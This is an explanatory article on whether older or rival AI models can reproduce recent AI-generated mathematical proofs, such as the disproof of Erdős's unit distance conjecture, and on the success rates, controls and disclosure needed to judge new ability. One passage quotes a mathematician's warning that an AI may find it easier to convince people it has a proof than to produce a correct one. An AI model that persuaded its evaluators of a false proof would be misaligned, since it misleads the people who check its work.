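# Whether older language models can reproduce recent AI-generated mathematical proofs, and what that shows about newer models

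## The question and the background it needs

When an AI company credits a new model with the proof of an open theorem, people outside the company often find that an earlier or rival model can produce the same proof. If that model could already prove the theorem, it is unclear what the new one added.

The best-known case concerns the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points in the plane. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased internal model had disproved it. Soon afterwards, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, a mathematician got the same disproof from the public model GPT-5.5 with a small hint. How much the second result diminishes the first depends on how the models differ, how often each succeeds, and exactly what each proved.

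### Versions of a model and ways of running it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which stay fixed while people use the model. A developer can make a new version by training for longer, on more data or with more weights, or by changing the training itself, for instance by adding new kinds of practice problems. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), this training teaches the models to write a long internal chain of thought before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

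A developer can also let a model work longer on each answer without changing its weights. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. More of it can allow a longer chain of thought or several parallel attempts. Users of GPT-5.5 can set the amount to one of five levels, from "none" to "xhigh", according to OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-5.5*.

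GPT-5.5 Pro, which features prominently in the unit distance case, is GPT-5.5 with more test-time compute. OpenAI describes it as "the same underlying model" in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, which generally means that the system runs several lines of reasoning at once and then chooses among them or merges them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* lists a price of $180 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, against $30 for plain GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 Pro solves a problem that GPT-5.5 can't solve at its ordinary setting, the difference therefore comes from the extra compute, not from further training. Much less is public about the internal model of May 2026. OpenAI called it a new general-purpose reasoning model, which doesn't tell us how its training differed from that of GPT-5.5.

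GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have a knowledge cutoff of 1 December 2025. Their training data includes nothing later, so neither can have memorised a disproof that appeared in May 2026. They can still receive later information through the prompt, and GPT-5.5 Pro can search the web if the user gives it that tool.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to do what it can. It includes prompts, tools, repeated tries and the software that people build around a model, known as a scaffold. A scaffold may give the model tools, a memory, helper copies of itself or a loop that checks its work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an example from mathematics. Its users turn a problem into a piece of code with a score to improve, and a language model then proposes better and better versions of the code. In November 2025, four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, reported that it had improved on the literature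 for some of the 67 such problems they covered, according to Understanding AI. Results of this kind are due partly to the loop and partly to the people who framed the problem for it.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a proof on one run and nonsense on the next. It makes more sense to ask how often a model proves a theorem than whether it can. Its success rate, p, is the share of independent attempts at one problem, under stated conditions, that end in a correct solution. Independent here means that no attempt draws on another. All of k such attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers write as pass@k, is what remains:

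pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a success rate of p = 1% per attempt will almost certainly fail if it tries once. Its chance of finding at least one proof rises to about 10% with ten attempts and about 63% with a hundred. With a hundred attempts, it is therefore more likely to produce a proof than a model with a 50% success rate that tries only once, even though the second model is fifty times as reliable on each attempt.

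One success by an earlier model shows that its p was above zero under the conditions of that run. It is little evidence of how large p is, especially when nobody has counted the failures. A few failures are also weak evidence that a model can't succeed, since a model with p = 1% will fail twenty times in a row about 82% of the time.

The formula also assumes that someone can identify the correct attempt. That is easy with exam questions, but a hundred attempts at a research problem may yield one proof and ninety-nine plausible failures, and experts would need days to find the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) is a companion paper by nine mathematicians outside OpenAI. In it, the number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood warned that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct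 one.

### The unit distance problem

Given n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 unit apart? For five points, the maximum is seven pairs. No one knows the exact maximum for large n, so mathematicians ask how fast it grows. Placing the points in a row, 1 unit apart, gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n.

Erdős saw that a finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1, because points can also be that far apart diagonally. With a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1, since 25 is both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². In general, the spacing is 1/√m, where m is a whole number that is a sum of two squares in many ways. The best choices for m are products of primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 (5, 13, 17 and so on), because each new prime of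 this kind doubles the number of neighbours. But the circle of neighbours has to fit inside the grid, so m cannot be much larger than n, and a number of that size can have at most about log n/log log n different prime factors. Doubling that many times multiplies the count by n^(C/log log n) for some constant C, so the grid yields n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs. As n increases, log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero.

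Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does essentially better, giving n^(1 + C/log log n) as the upper bound. He sometimes stated a weaker form, n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is any quantity that tends to zero as n grows. The best upper bound proved so far, from 1984, is far higher, at around n^(4/3).

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, which presents the disproof, shows that for some fixed δ > 0 there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. The gain in the exponent therefore does not shrink to zero as n grows, which disproves both forms of the conjecture. The model's proof gave no value for δ. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gave a value of about 6 × 10^(−38), and Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step to reach δ = 0.014. Even this value makes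 a substantial difference only for enormous sets of points, since n^0.014 is about 25 when n is 10^100. People on mathematics forums soon took the argument further, several of them with help from GPT-5.5 Pro, and *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a running table of the bounds, lists a δ of about 0.036 from late May 2026.

The two forms of the conjecture matter when judging whether a model has reproduced a disproof, because two models could both have "disproved Erdős" while proving theorems of different strength. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* presents a one-page disproof by the mathematician Levent Alpöge of the 1946 form alone. It shows that no constant C works, which is a weaker result than a fixed gain δ.

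The new construction replaces the grid with a structure from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. A grid point with coordinates a and b can stand for the Gaussian integer a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split in two among the Gaussian integers; for example, 5 is (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 is (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^k numbers of equal length from k primes, so each added prime doubles the count, as in Erdős's grid. Erdős used more and more primes in this one system, whereas OpenAI's model fixed a set of t primes and used a sequence of larger number systems, called fields, whose degree f tends to infinity. In such a field each of the t primes splits into f pairs of factors instead of one, so there are 2^(tf) ways to choose. Not every choice corresponds to a number in the field, but this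 reduces the count by at most a factor of H^f for some constant H. If 2^t is larger than H, the number of remaining unit-length steps grows exponentially with f. These steps lie in a grid of 2f dimensions, and a projection maps them to the plane with their length still 1. The number of points, n, also grows exponentially with f, so the gain is a fixed power of n.

The difficult part is finding fields that keep H small while all the chosen primes continue to split. Number theorists already knew how to do this. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that suitable infinite towers of fields exist, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna later controlled how primes split in them. Alon and colleagues single out the decision to let the degree go to infinity as new. In the same work, Sawin explains why people had little reason to try it. The method only gives Erdős's old bound in any fixed field, however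 large, so testing a few fields gives no sign that larger ones help. The ingredients were in print long before December 2025, and GPT-5.5's training data probably included most of them.

### OpenAI's account of May 2026

OpenAI stressed that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, built a scaffold to search through proof strategies, or aimed the model at the unit distance problem. Staff had run it on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether advanced models could contribute to research, and this proof was among the results. OpenAI called it the first time an AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics.

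According to the paper that contains the proof, an AI wrote the problem statement. The prompt asked for a complete proof or disproof, ruled out partial progress and suggested no method. An automatic grader then reported high confidence that the model's answer was correct, and people studied it closely only after that. Sawin credits Lijie Chen of OpenAI with using the model and Chen's colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney with verifying the result. OpenAI published the prompt and the model's unedited final response, which is about three pages long.

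The model produced the proof without a scaffold, but the grader did the sorting that repeated attempts at hard problems require. OpenAI did not say how large the collection was or how many wrong proofs came out of it, an omission Wood also had in mind when she cautioned against hasty conclusions. OpenAI did publish a plot of how often its models solve this one problem at different amounts of test-time compute.

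### Three claims in one announcement

An announcement of an AI-generated proof can make three claims: that the theorem is true, that an AI found the proof, and that the new model can do what earlier ones could not.

The evidence that the theorem is true is now better than for most published mathematics. Specialists checked the argument before the announcement, and computers have since checked it in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI can write out a proof so that a small, trusted program, the kernel, verifies every step. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. On 28 May 2026, Logical Intelligence released a 33,087-line Lean version that took two textbook theorems as given (*Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove*, 2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had found errors in an earlier wording of those two theorems, a kind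 of mistake that the kernel cannot catch. A version without these unproved assumptions followed a month later. Passages from an essay by Buzzard, reproduced by the forum user skybrian in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, describe how Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided the company's model Sol through three weeks of work and 1.2 million lines of Lean. Buzzard ran the code and found that it proved the hard number theory on which the disproof rests.

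The claim that an AI found the proof is a separate matter, and such claims have failed before. In October 2025 OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The solutions were sound, but mathematicians had already solved the problems. One of the staff withdrew the statement after Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of these problems, and others pointed this out, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. In the unit distance case, Alon and colleagues traced the ideas behind the proof through decades of literature and still credited the theorem to the model.

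Checking a proof in Lean or searching the literature doesn't show whether an earlier model would have failed to find it. A proof can be correct, new and entirely machine-made whether last year's model would have solved the same problem 1% of the time or 40%. OpenAI wrote that the disproof shows the depth of reasoning that "these systems now support". Many readers will take "now" as a comparison with its earlier models, though OpenAI did not write that those models could not have found the disproof. That comparison is the claim in dispute, and testing it requires running the earlier models.

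## Proofs that earlier or rival models have found again

A few people have tried to reproduce a famous AI proof with another model and reported success. The strength of this evidence depends on which model produced the proof, when that model was released, what the prompt contained, whether the model could search the web, how many attempts failed first, and who checked the answer. The best-known reports all omit some of these details.

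### GPT-5.5 Pro and the unit distance conjecture

Much of the argument started when Xiao Ma, a mathematician who had earlier made progress on Hilbert's sixth problem, reproduced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro. That model was already on sale when OpenAI announced its result. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians behind the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, passed the news on. Much of what is public about Ma's exchange with the model comes from *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who read the whole transcript.

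Hoel reports that Ma first told the model that a disproof was already known, then asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one of them. Hoel found essentially no other hints and judged that the model reached exactly the result OpenAI had announced.

OpenAI's internal model was given less information, because its prompt did not indicate whether the conjecture was true. Most mathematicians expected it to be true. OpenAI also published only one prompt and one answer, with no human message in between. Hoel points out that outsiders can't tell how many other prompts the company tried first.

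Ma's choice among the ideas may have mattered as much as the news that a disproof existed. OpenAI's proof and the companion paper were already public, and both rely on number fields of growing degree. A mathematician who had read them could recognise the promising idea in a list without mentioning it in the prompt. Hoel replies that a simple program could replace the mathematician by telling the model to pursue each of its ideas fully, one after another. The process would then no longer need Ma's judgement midway, but someone would still have to pick out the correct proof from the failed ones at the end.

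The model can't have memorised the disproof, given its knowledge cutoff. It could still have found it online, and it is unknown whether Ma had switched web search on. Hoel mentions no searches but doesn't say that search was off.

It is also unknown how many attempts Ma made. A success on the first attempt would make a 1% success rate hard to believe if nobody else had tried, but Ma was surely not the only person with access to GPT-5.5 Pro and a reason to try. If a hundred people had each tried once, at least one would probably have succeeded even at a 1% success rate, and the others would probably not have reported their failures.

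It is also unclear who checked the model's output. plby's *Erdos90* provides a Lean version of the original OpenAI proof, but a computer check of that proof does not verify a different proof of the same theorem. Ma and Gowers are both capable of spotting a bad argument, which makes an obvious error less likely. Accounts also differ on the model's name. Hoel calls it GPT-5.5 Pro in one place and ChatGPT 5.5 in others, while Understanding AI calls it GPT-5.5. Since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro share the same weights, the difference affects only the resources needed for the success.

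Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied to the reproduction that the new model shifts the "intelligence curve" and so makes such discoveries easier, according to The Intrinsic Perspective. That is compatible with everything Ma reported. The remaining disagreement is about how often each model succeeds and at what cost, which a single transcript can't settle. Hoel also asked about GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3. Some older version must be too weak to find the disproof however people prompt it, but Hoel had no idea which one and thought nobody else did either.

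The exchange is good evidence that a public model could reach the disproof with a short hint and an expert choosing among its ideas. It doesn't show whether the model could have done so from OpenAI's own prompt. That would be easy to test, because OpenAI published the prompt. Anyone with a GPT-5.5 Pro account could run it repeatedly with search off and count the correct answers, though an expert would have to read each one.

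### Claude Mythos and a weaker theorem

Employees of Anthropic, a rival developer, soon said that its model Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, the engineer Sholto Douglas wrote on X that the model does it with a "cute, simple proof". He saw this as a sign of "serious overhang", meaning ability that existing models have but nobody has used yet.

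Anthropic had announced Mythos in April 2026, before OpenAI's disproof, and withheld it from the public as too great a cybersecurity threat. Its success can show whether models from more than one company could have found the disproof that spring, but not what OpenAI's latest training added, because Mythos is not an ancestor of OpenAI's internal model.

Anthropic's staff ran Mythos in a scaffold that gave the problem to several copies of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with Mythos as the underlying model. The copies worked independently. One copy then summarised the approaches and passed them to further copies, which also worked independently. Staff had built this system after an AI solved another Erdős problem, number 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another.

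This arrangement makes a success rate hard to define. The copies in the first round are independent attempts, as pass@k requires, but later copies are not, because they all start from the same summary and one good idea in it can help them all. OpenAI says it used no such scaffold, so the two companies' results would not be directly comparable even if both models had proved the same theorem. The number of copies, the prompt, the exact version of Mythos and whether the copies could search the web are all unknown.

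The proof that Anthropic published, which its model Opus 4.7 prepared, establishes less than OpenAI's. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* shows that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least

n^(1 + c·log log log n/log log n)

unit distances, where c is a positive constant. Since log log log n grows without limit, this eventually exceeds Erdős's 1946 bound for any constant C. But the extra term in the exponent still shrinks to zero, so the weaker form of the conjecture survives this proof, though not OpenAI's.

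The construction needs many different steps of length 1 between points of the set. If a² + b² = 4, then a step of a across and b up has length 2, and halving all the coordinates makes it 1. The equation has only four whole-number solutions, (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), but it has infinitely many in a suitable number field of degree d. These solutions form a group with d/4 independent generators, so combining a few of them yields a vast number of others.

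Counting the solutions below a certain size gives roughly (log d)^(d/4) different steps, apart from a factor at most exponential in d. A point set large enough to hold these steps has about n = d^(4d) points. The gain in the exponent is the logarithm of the number of steps divided by the logarithm of n, or a constant times (log log d)/(log d). This ratio tends to zero as d grows, while in OpenAI's construction it does not shrink.

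Like OpenAI's proof, Anthropic's takes its fields from a Golod–Shafarevich tower. Anthropic's tower starts with the square root of 111,546,435, the product of the eight primes from 3 to 23. But the proof's unit-length steps come from units (integers of the field whose reciprocals are also integers of the field) rather than from splitting ordinary primes.

Mythos also led to a simpler construction, which Terence Tao compared with those of Erdős and OpenAI in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (What's new, July 2026). The construction uses fields that contain i and the square roots of many primes. Each added square root doubles the degree, so the degree grows quickly without an infinite tower. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used fields of this kind in the one-page disproof of the 1946 form.

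Tao gives a rule of thumb that explains how the constructions rank in strength. A construction that multiplies t primes in a field where they split well gains about log 2/log t in the exponent. In Erdős's grid, t grows, so the gain shrinks, whereas OpenAI's model kept t fixed. In the square-root construction, t also grows, but so slowly that log t is comparable to log log log n. The table gives each construction's extra term in the exponent, with the unknown constants set to 1 to show how fast the terms shrink.

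| Construction | Extra term in the exponent | When log log n = 100 | When log log n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | C/log log n | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Anthropic's published proof | c·log log log n/log log n | 0.046 | 0.0009 |
| Mythos's square-root construction, with the best parameters | c/log log log n | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI's construction | δ | δ | δ |

The mathematician Daniel Litt called Mythos's result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's, according to The Decoder. The gap may be weak evidence of the model's limits. Tao notes that putting Golod–Shafarevich towers back into the square-root construction recovers OpenAI's full theorem, and Reservoir describes Alpöge's page as deliberately giving up the stronger bound to use more elementary ingredients. Mythos also reportedly found OpenAI's own solution in some runs, which would mean it reproduced the whole theorem. However, leakage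 would matter most in those runs, since a model with web access could have read the answer.

There is less reason to suspect that Mythos copied its published proof. A model that had copied OpenAI's argument would probably have reached OpenAI's bound, but Mythos often took a different route to a weaker one. The news that the conjecture was false may still have helped it. Tao could easily imagine someone finding the square-root construction first, as a fairly natural change to Erdős's grid, and later strengthening it into OpenAI's. On that view, Mythos's simpler proof was closer than OpenAI's to what mathematicians already knew.

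Computers have checked part of this work, the square-root construction. On 11 June 2026, Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated Alpöge's page into Lean in one working day, directed by a single Claude Code session. A separate program then confirmed that the Lean code proves exactly the stated theorem. Anthropic's published proof uses different fields and needs its own check, and it is unclear who has gone through it line by line.

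### The Jacobian conjecture

Two months later, on 19 July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A researcher at OpenAI then reported that one of OpenAI's models could find it too.

The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). Keller conjectured that whenever the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that Alpöge's counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three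 different points to the same place. No map can undo that, because it would have to send one point back to three.

Checking such a counterexample takes little more than algebra. A computer can calculate the determinant and substitute the three points. When Kevin Buzzard woke in London the next morning, others had already verified the result in Lean. It is much less clear how the model found the map. Alpöge credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with suggesting the problem, but the prompt and the number of attempts are unknown.

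Aaron Lou of OpenAI reportedly re-derived the counterexample with an internal version of Codex and no web search. The model therefore could not have looked it up online, but it could have taken it from its training data or the prompt, since a counterexample of this kind is only a short list of polynomials. It is not known whether either contained it.

The larger difficulty is that Lou's model has no public name or release date, so it may be older than Claude Fable 5, or newer and stronger. The report is some evidence that OpenAI had a model capable of the discovery by the time Lou ran it, but it shows very little about what models could do before July 2026.

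The Jacobian problem would nonetheless suit a proper control better than the unit distance problem. Someone could run an older public model on it a thousand times, with search off, and have a short program test every map the model proposes, so nobody would need to read a thousand attempted proofs. Even a success rate of 0.1% would then have a good chance of showing up. Asking for a counterexample would still give the model one hint, that the conjecture is false.

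### A hypergraph problem and OpenAI's August results

A Ramsey-type problem about hypergraphs, which GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solved in March 2026, may provide a closer comparison. A hypergraph is a network whose links can join more than two points at once, and Ramsey-type problems ask how large a structure can grow before some pattern has to appear in it. The problem comes from FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced on 27 January 2026. The benchmark consists of unsolved problems that have resisted serious attempts by professional mathematicians, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

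Other models, some older than GPT-5.4 Pro, reportedly solved the problem later in Epoch's own scaffold, but this is unconfirmed. If true, it has an advantage over Ma's exchange and the Mythos runs, because one organisation outside the competing developers would have tested several models with the same software. The value of the comparison would still depend on how many attempts each model made and whether any of them could look up the solution that GPT-5.4 Pro had already found. The new scaffold might also partly explain an older model's success, unless GPT-5.4 Pro had used it too.

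On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by an unreleased model named Astra. Three of them settle problems that Erdős posed, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, reports OpenAI's statement that each solution cost less than $2,000 at the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company already sold. Outsiders could use this figure to design a control with Sol, since the same budget would buy about as many tokens as Astra used.

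Trying Sol once on each of the ten problems would then cost at most $20,000. Twenty tries at each would cost up to $400,000 and could still easily yield no proof of a problem that Sol solves 1% of the time. For an outsider, showing that Sol couldn't have found these proofs is far more expensive than showing that it could have, which takes only one success per problem.

Willison also points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. Google DeepMind has been more open about its failures. One of its teams reported in May 2026 that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine. The other 344 problems are useful for testing newer models because DeepMind has already recorded that an earlier system failed to solve them. However, DeepMind's agent worked in Lean,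 so some of the failures may reflect the difficulty of writing a formal proof rather than finding the idea.

### Grading the evidence

The grades below rate how much each case shows about models released before the one credited with the proof. Strong evidence would come from running a named earlier model on the original prompt without web search, counting all attempts, and having the answer checked independently.

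| Case | Credited model | Reproducing model and who ran it | Known conditions | Unknown | Evidence about earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI's internal model, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, from the same developer and on sale by May 2026; Xiao Ma | Ma said that a disproof was known, asked for ideas and had the model expand on one | Web search, number of attempts, checker | Moderate: a public model succeeded with help, but its success rate is unknown |
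| Unit distance conjecture, mainly the 1946 form | OpenAI's internal model, May 2026 | Claude Mythos, from a rival and announced in April 2026; Anthropic staff | Copies worked in parallel and shared a summary; a Lean check covers the square-root construction | Exact version, prompt, web search, number of copies, checker of the published proof | Weak for OpenAI's earlier models; moderate for what a rival's model could do |
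| Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | An internal version of Codex, from a rival; Aaron Lou | Reportedly no web search | Underlying model, release date, prompt, number of attempts, checker | Very weak: the model may be newer than the credited one |
| Ramsey-type hypergraph problem | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Several models, some reportedly older; Epoch AI | Reportedly one scaffold for all of them | Names of the models, prompt, web search, number of attempts, checker | Unconfirmed, but potentially the strongest of the four |

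## The case that a proof without a control shows no new ability

Erik Hoel drew a sceptical conclusion from Ma's reproduction. Writing in The Intrinsic Perspective in May 2026, Hoel called OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture historic and accepted that an AI had found it, but denied that it showed any advance over earlier models. The argument has four premises:

1. A claim that a new model has a new ability is a claim that it differs from earlier models.
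2. To show a difference, someone has to run a control: an earlier model on the same problem, under the same conditions.
3. OpenAI published no control with its announcement.
4. A public model, GPT-5.5 Pro, has since reproduced the disproof, which suggests that a control would have succeeded.

The disproof alone therefore doesn't show that the new model can do anything new.

Hoel compares Ma's hint to the magic feather in Disney's *Dumbo*. The elephant thinks he needs the feather to fly, until he loses it and discovers that he could fly all along. On the most sceptical reading, a very expensive round of training only removed the need to tell the model that a disproof existed. Hoel presents this as all that anyone can be sure of, not as his best guess, and thinks the new model probably does better on some mathematics benchmarks.

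### What a control has to rule out

A company can get a famous result from a new model that is no better than the last one, for example by trying it on a long list of problems. The main catalogue of Erdős problems contained 652 open ones in August 2026, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which introduces a benchmark drawn from the catalogue. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving each problem would have a 48% chance of solving at least one. A company that ran every new model on the whole list and announced any success would therefore have a result to announce for about half its models, even if none was better than the last.

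The problem may also have been easier than it looked. Bloom, who runs the catalogue, thinks that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Mathematicians had, by contrast, written numerous papers on the unit distance conjecture, and Adamczewski and Bloom count its solution among those that mark a watershed. But they acknowledge that a famous problem can be solved by a small tweak that everyone missed. Most experts had also expected this conjecture to be true. If the disproof was easy once someone looked for it, an earlier model should find it too.

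Better elicitation, such as rewriting the prompt many times, is another possible cause. Hoel also wonders whether OpenAI gave the internal model extra training for this kind of problem without renaming it, which would contradict the company's account.

A larger budget can have the same effect. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). That success alone doesn't show how much the model contributed and how much the money did. A fair control would run the earlier model on the same budget.

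Finally, a problem may have stayed open because few capable people had worked on it in the right way. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied OpenAI's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier to spend as much time looking for one. A reader quoted this passage from the companion paper in a discussion of the disproof on the newsletter of Marcus, an AI industry critic. Hoel sees a similar pattern in Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos. Existing models turned out to be able to find its main example of an unknown software flaw by searching systematically, but few people had put serious resources into such searches. Neglect can explain why a problem was still available for a new model to solve, but finding out whether an earlier model would have solved it requires running that model.

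### Counting the attempts

To judge whether a success came from trying a long list of problems, readers need to know how long the list was. The useful figure is the yield, the share of the listed problems that a model solves. A model with a yield of 0.1% solves about four problems from a list of 4,000. If its developer announced only those four, the model would look strong at mathematics.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and stated that the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems. The manuscripts form 372 sets, each of which can contain a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). If each set counts as one success, the model succeeded on about 9.3% of the problems it attempted.

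Stricter counts of success give lower yields. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, gives a yield of 5.9%. When the paper was written, four days after the release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. Counting only those gives about 156 successes, or 3.9%. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, too few to change these yields much.

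Even 3.9% is far too high to be explained by one easy problem or one lucky hit in a long search. The budget was also modest. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so an elaborate scaffold can't explain them. But these figures describe the runs that succeeded, and don't show how many times OpenAI ran the model on each problem.

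The October figures also don't show how many problems on the same list an earlier model would have solved, and OpenAI's statement doesn't give that number. The figures are compatible with GPT-5.5 Pro solving 5% of the problems, or about 200, in which case the new model solved less than twice as many, or only 0.1%, in which case the new model solved 93 times as many.

Comparing yields from different lists of problems does not reliably show that a model has improved. In *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten results it announced in August. That would be a yield of 2%, and comparing it with the October yield would suggest that OpenAI's models had improved more than fourfold in two months. But OpenAI had described the August results as "a selection of ten", in a statement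 quoted by Human Progress, and a commenter on Calegari's blog had heard that many more remained unreleased. If so, the August yield was higher than 2%. The August and October problems may also have differed in difficulty, which would account for some of the difference in yield.

Google DeepMind's nine successes from 353 Erdős problems raise the same difficulty, and there is also a problem with how they were counted. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the 353 were formal statements, some being parts or variants of the same problem. The nine that DeepMind's agent resolved belong to seven problems, of which it unambiguously settled four. The statements were those that volunteers had already written in Lean, and were not selected for difficulty or interest.

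A proper control would use OpenAI's own list, including the problems that the new model failed to solve. Suppose that two equally good models each have a 5% chance of solving any problem on a list of 1,000. The first solves about 50. If someone then runs the second model once on just those 50, it will solve two or three and look twenty times worse. A second run of the first model on the same 50 would show the mistake, because it too would solve only two or three.

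### Tao's four complaints and a fifth

Terence Tao makes four complaints about the public evidence in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the written version of his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. People announce successes and keep quiet about failures. They often leave out the resources used, including the number of attempts and the compute. They often don't disclose how much human guidance the model had, or how much the problem overlaps with earlier literature.

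With its October release, OpenAI answered the complaint about failures and part of the one about cost. It revealed less about human guidance because, according to Leech and colleagues, it published the prompts for only ten results.

It takes an expert to judge how much a proof overlaps with the literature. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat from close up) with an object from another field, ergodic theory. Sauer still called the solutions deeply creative. In a lecture quoted in Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao attributed AI's success to the mature theories and textbooks that mathematicians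 have built.

This overlap matters for a comparison between models only if their training data differ. If both models learned Sauer's trick in training, it gives neither an advantage. But a newer model may have learned from a crucial paper published after the older model's knowledge cutoff. A control could correct for this by including the paper in the older model's prompt.

Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth complaint, that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems, so nobody knows when models first became able to prove the announced results. This is a more general form of Hoel's objection. Tao's four complaints don't cover it, because he was concerned with whether some AI tools can do some research-level mathematics, at some cost and with some supervision. A company could address that concern by disclosing its new model's failures, the money spent and the prompts used, and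 readers still wouldn't know whether the previous model would have done as well.

Tao mentions one project, First Proof, that did work under controlled conditions. It collects research-level problems that its contributors have solved but never posted solutions to online, so a model can't look them up. For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, using models that were public on 28 May 2026, and experts refereed the answers. At least one system produced a passing solution for seven of the problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. That supports Hoel's suspicion that models on sale in May 2026 could already do more than people had noticed. But all ten problems had short proofs that a person had already found, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, which makes them an easier test than unsolved problems.

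### How well the premises hold

The premise that a new ability is one earlier models lacked is sound for claims about a particular model. But an announcement can also be news about what AI in general can do. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results such as the unit distance disproof as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. The disproof would be just as important as evidence of this if GPT-5.5 Pro could already have found it. Hoel's argument doesn't apply to this kind of claim and wasn't meant to.

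OpenAI published no full control, but its plot of success rates on the unit distance problem can serve some of the purposes of one. The plot covers a single problem, which became famous as an AI result only because the new model had solved it, so the plot can't show how the models compare on problems in general. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* observes that the most impressive results have come from AI companies that disclosed little about their experiments. Outsiders have begun to run their own comparisons. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 problems, only the newest solved any.

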